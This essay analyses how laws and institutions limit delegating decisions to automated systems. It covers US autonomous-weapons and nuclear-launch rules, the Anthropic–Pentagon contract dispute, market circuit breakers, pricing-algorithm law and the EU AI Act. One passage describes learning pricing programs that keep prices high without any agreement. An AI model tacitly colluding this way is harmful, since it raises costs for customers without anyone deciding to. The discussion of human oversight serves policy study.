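Slowing a machine down can mean losing to a faster opponent, as in the speed race between two sides that each fear the other has automated. In the example, slowing down is worthwhile as long as the good result, originally worth 10, remains worth more than about 3.3. A company deciding whether to enter a market can usually meet that condition, but a battery facing a real anti-radar missile can't, because a delay that would have saved the Tornado could get the battery's crew killed.

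It also helps to separate the steps that must be fast from those that can't be undone. In less than two minutes, SAC had ordered its crews to start their engines, which would have helped the bombers escape a real attack, but the aircraft stayed on the ground. Hart and Goldwater thought this prudent, and they wanted to keep the officers who judge whether an attack is happening separate from those who respond to it. But a reversible action may still alarm an opponent. According to the National Security Archive, when journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and start their own, an unnamed official would not rule it out.

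Even when no person can judge each shot in time, a supervisor can decide when and where to allow automatic fire, and against which kinds of target. A Patriot commander has perhaps a minute to judge one radar blip, but hours to find out how many friendly aircraft will be flying that night and how many enemy missiles are likely to come.

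## What limits do laws and institutions place on such delegation?

A Patriot commander who switches on automatic fire for a night is using authority that superiors gave him under rules officials wrote long before. Such rules can control which decisions a machine may make, how fast it may act, how much damage it can do, and who is accountable for the result. Military rules mostly call for human judgment and hold people accountable, while financial rules mostly limit speed and losses. Few rules outside these two fields deal with automated strategy.

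### Human judgment over the use of force

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The Arms Control Association pointed out that neither version defines "appropriate levels". A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the directive bans no particular weapon. Some vagueness is defensible, because a missile defence that has seconds to react can't allow as much deliberation as a planned raid, but the directive doesn't specify a minimum time for human judgment.

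The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review. A weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. This limits the delegation, but the commander decides how much time and area to allow.

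Much of the delegation discussed so far falls outside the directive. It excludes cyber operations, so it would not cover an agent that breaks into an enemy's computers. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, such as a program that recommends whether to start a war. It does not bind the CIA either, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*. Even among weapons, some can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes.

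On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered an update of the directive by 3 September and a review every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. Any new version would replace the 2023 wording.

Military doctrine is already moving towards less human involvement. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes unpublished targeting guidance, approved in April, under which AI would eventually initiate actions while people monitor. According to the guidance, the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The guidance and the reply can both be true, since only the reply is about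 current practice. The Pentagon also plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command in initial operation by October 2027, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

Congress may make the rule more precise. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that would require people to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to keep records of how weapons chose their targets and collect reports of failures and near misses. Its testing office would have to check that weapons work against adversaries who adapt, the test that KataGo failed. The Pentagon has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The requirements Liang lists include adequate data for the operator, but no minimum time to use it.

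This bill is not law. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that by mid-November the House had passed its own version and the Senate had not taken up the committee's version. Both bills lapse if Congress does not enact a compromise by 3 January 2027.

American allies use similar language. The Cove, a website of the Australian Army, quotes a British requirement for "appropriate human oversight" and a NATO one for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, but no treaty specifically on them is in force. The talks require consensus, so a few states can block an agreement that most others want. In September 2025, 42 states declared that the latest draft was a good enough basis for negotiations.

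### Who may order a nuclear launch?

Rules on nuclear weapons are more specific about which decision needs a person. In December 2024 Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The wording appears in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The AGORA database titles the section a "sense of Congress", which normally states a view without creating a penalty.

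Because the enacted wording covers only the "execution" of the president's decision, an automated system could assess an attack and recommend a response, provided that a person carried out the order. In July 2024 Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues had proposed keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" the decision, but the Senate left their amendment on the table (Congressional Record, 2024). The difference matters because the NORAD failures of 1979 and 1980 were errors in the information people received, when displays wrongly showed missiles on the way.

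The Biden administration adopted a rule similar to Markey's for government agencies in October 2024. The White House memorandum of June 2026 rescinded both the national security memorandum behind that rule and the associated guidance, so the rule apparently no longer applies. The new memorandum calls for a classified annex, which may contain a replacement. The Senate committee's bill would forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing nuclear targets.

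In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) links this position to the American policy. Their one-sentence statement included no means of verification. A year later, more than a hundred states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, which urged human control and oversight, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Such resolutions are not binding, and no treaty forbids a state from building a fully automatic version of Perimeter.

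### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also set limits by contract. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that companies selling AI models to the Pentagon accept "any lawful use". Anthropic refused. According to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), the company sought contract terms that barred the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and for surveillance of Americans. Hegseth said it must allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. President Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Anthropic's Claude, and Hegseth sought to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for threats of foreign sabotage. Anthropic sued in response.

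The government's strongest argument is in the June memorandum, which requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. An unelected supplier able to switch off a commander's software in mid-battle would be another player whose moves he has to predict. But a clause about permitted uses is different from a remote switch, and both sides can agree on it years before any battle. If "any lawful use" becomes the only condition, the only limits on autonomous weapons will be legal ones. At present that mostly means the directive's undefined "appropriate levels", which the Pentagon itself can revise.

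### Stopping a market without understanding it

Financial regulators have written more exact rules. Since 2010 the SEC's market access rule has required brokers to run automatic checks that block orders before they reach an exchange if they would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or look like errors. Brokers must control these checks themselves, and their chief executives must certify them every year. Knight Capital had a limit that was not connected to its orders, and the SEC punished it under this rule.

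Exchanges also limit how fast prices can move. For most of the day, shares in most large American companies may not trade more than 5 percent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If a share stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes. When the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, the whole stock market normally stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13 percent, and at 20 percent it closes for the day. The 7 percent rule halted trading four times in March 2020, when nobody had a reliable model of what the pandemic would do to the economy.

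EU law limits the program's owner too. A firm that trades by algorithm must cap the price, value and number of its orders and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately. Its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also test every year whether its systems can handle twice the heaviest message traffic of the previous six months.

A limit can change the behaviour it is meant to contain. In January 2016 China introduced market-wide trading halts, triggered when prices fell by 5 and 7 percent. Once prices neared the first threshold, traders hurried to sell before they were locked in. The market closed early twice in four days, and the regulator dropped the scheme. Regulators therefore need some knowledge of how traders will react to set a threshold, though much less than they would need to predict prices.

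These rules also cover only trading. No similar rule capped Zillow's purchases of houses, and nothing would have paused the housing market if the company's forecasts had gone wrong.

### Prices, boards and the EU's AI Act

American competition law's main ban on price-fixing requires an agreement, which makes it hard to apply to pricing programs. The programs that Calvano and colleagues studied kept prices high without an agreement. Courts and legislators have therefore focused on cases in which competitors share software or data.

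RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the Justice Department sued it, alleging that it used landlords' private data to help them avoid competing. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop using competitors' private data when recommending rents. It could still train its models on such data once it was at least a year old. In August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled for the makers of hotel-pricing software in *Gibson v. Cendyn*. The court held that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip did not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same program. The customers who sued did not claim that the program pooled the hotels' confidential data.

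New York and California have gone further. A New York law in force since December 2025 forbids residential landlords to set rents with software that coordinates prices among them. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers all industries. It bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy and coercing anyone into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. Two petrol stations whose separate pricing programs each learn not to undercut the other would probably break neither law. A rule about results, such as a maximum margin, could cover them, but regulators would then have to decide what margin is fair.

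Company law limits who can make a company's largest decisions. In Delaware, the legal home of most big American companies, every director must be human and the board must direct the company's business. The law protects directors who rely in good faith on carefully chosen experts. The statute lists officers, employees, committees and other persons but not software, and it seems unsettled whether relying on a program's advice would be protected too. A board that adopted a program's merger plan without scrutiny would be taking a risk. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting without a proper valuation. Delaware soon allowed companies to exempt directors from damages for carelessness, however. A board may also leave everyday matters such as prices to managers and their programs.

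The most detailed general rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, reject its output and stop it. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery.

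Even then, Article 14 will apply to few strategic decisions. The Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and its list of high-risk uses does not include trading shares, setting petrol prices or choosing which market to enter. The list is meant to protect people whom a system judges, such as job applicants, rather than the system's owners, who might lose to a competitor.

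### Could a cap work in war?

A cap on losses can work even when nobody knows what will go wrong, so it seems well suited to war, where models are least reliable. Armies have long accepted limits of this kind on mines, which are automatic weapons, and the limits don't depend on predicting who will come near them. A Hague convention of 1907 forbade unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. A 1996 protocol requires at least nine in ten anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days.

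A cap on automatic fire does more harm when the enemy keeps fighting. In an invented example, an air-defence battery can fire automatically at twelve targets. Either a fault makes it mistake twelve friendly aircraft for missiles, or an enemy fires twelve real missiles. The table compares unlimited automatic fire with a limit of four shots, assuming every shot hits.

| | Fault | Real attack |
|---|---|---|
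| **No limit** | 12 friendly aircraft lost | No missiles get through |
| **Four automatic shots** | 4 friendly aircraft lost | 8 missiles get through |

If losing an aircraft is as bad as letting a missile through, the limit helps only when a fault is more likely than an attack. The commander therefore needs a rough forecast of which is more likely, and an enemy who knows the limit can use it up by sending four decoys first. A broker whose limit stops its program usually gives up some profit but is not exposed to enemy fire. When an exchange halts trading, it stops the broker's competitors too.

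No institution can halt both sides in a war, but the two sides can agree on limits in advance. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until it expired in February 2026. A similar treaty on automation would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can count missiles and warheads but not the decisions a computer is allowed to make.

Caps on the number of automatic actions also fail when a single action can do most of the harm. One mistaken nuclear launch could do far more harm than four mistaken shots at aircraft, because it could start a war. The only useful cap on automatic nuclear launches is therefore zero, which amounts to requiring a human decision.

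### Who answers for an act nobody foresaw?

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that we can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine's act only if they could have predicted and controlled it. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so sometimes neither the manufacturer nor the operator can do this. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

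Robert Sparrow (2007) applied the problem to war in *Killer Robots*. He argued that if an autonomous weapon attacks soldiers who have surrendered, no one can fairly be held responsible. Its programmers may have warned that it could make such mistakes, the commander who sent it did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical because he held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death.

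The commander is arguably responsible for taking a risk, just as an officer who fires inaccurate shells near a village is responsible for the deaths even though he can't predict where each shell will land. Sparrow considered this comparison and thought it became less fair as the weapon made more of the choice itself. The disagreement is about whether a person must foresee the particular act or only the kind of danger. Regulators usually require only the latter. Nobody at Knight foresaw that old code would start buying shares, but the SEC could still penalise the company because it lacked working controls.

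That solution is less satisfying when people have died. A fine on a company shows that it fell below a standard, but doesn't identify any person as having done wrong. Under international law a state is responsible for what its armed forces and their machines do, but convicting a person of a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent their subordinates' crimes, but that rule is hard to apply to a machine, because a machine can't commit a crime.

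Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two conditions for keeping people responsible. The system must respond to the facts and moral reasons that matter to the people who design and use it. Its acts must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do and their own responsibility for it. Having someone press a button without understanding the system does not meet the second condition, whereas a missile defence system that fires without a human command might meet both.

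By this standard, the shooting down of the British Tornado was a failure of control even though a crew made the decision. The Patriot system did not respond to the fact that the aircraft was friendly, and nobody had trained the crew to recognise false alarms. An incomplete model makes both conditions hard to meet, because designers can't make a system respond to a fact they never thought of, and users can't understand a weakness that nobody has found. Users can still know that such weaknesses probably exist, which is enough to blame them for giving the system more authority than they could tolerate being misused.

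Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The Department of Defense requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to use appropriate care and obey the law of war. The operator acts last and often has the least time. Madeleine Elish (2019) called such a person a "moral crumple zone", because he absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A rule that holds operators accountable without guaranteeing them time or information gives their superiors someone to punish but does little to prevent further mistakes.
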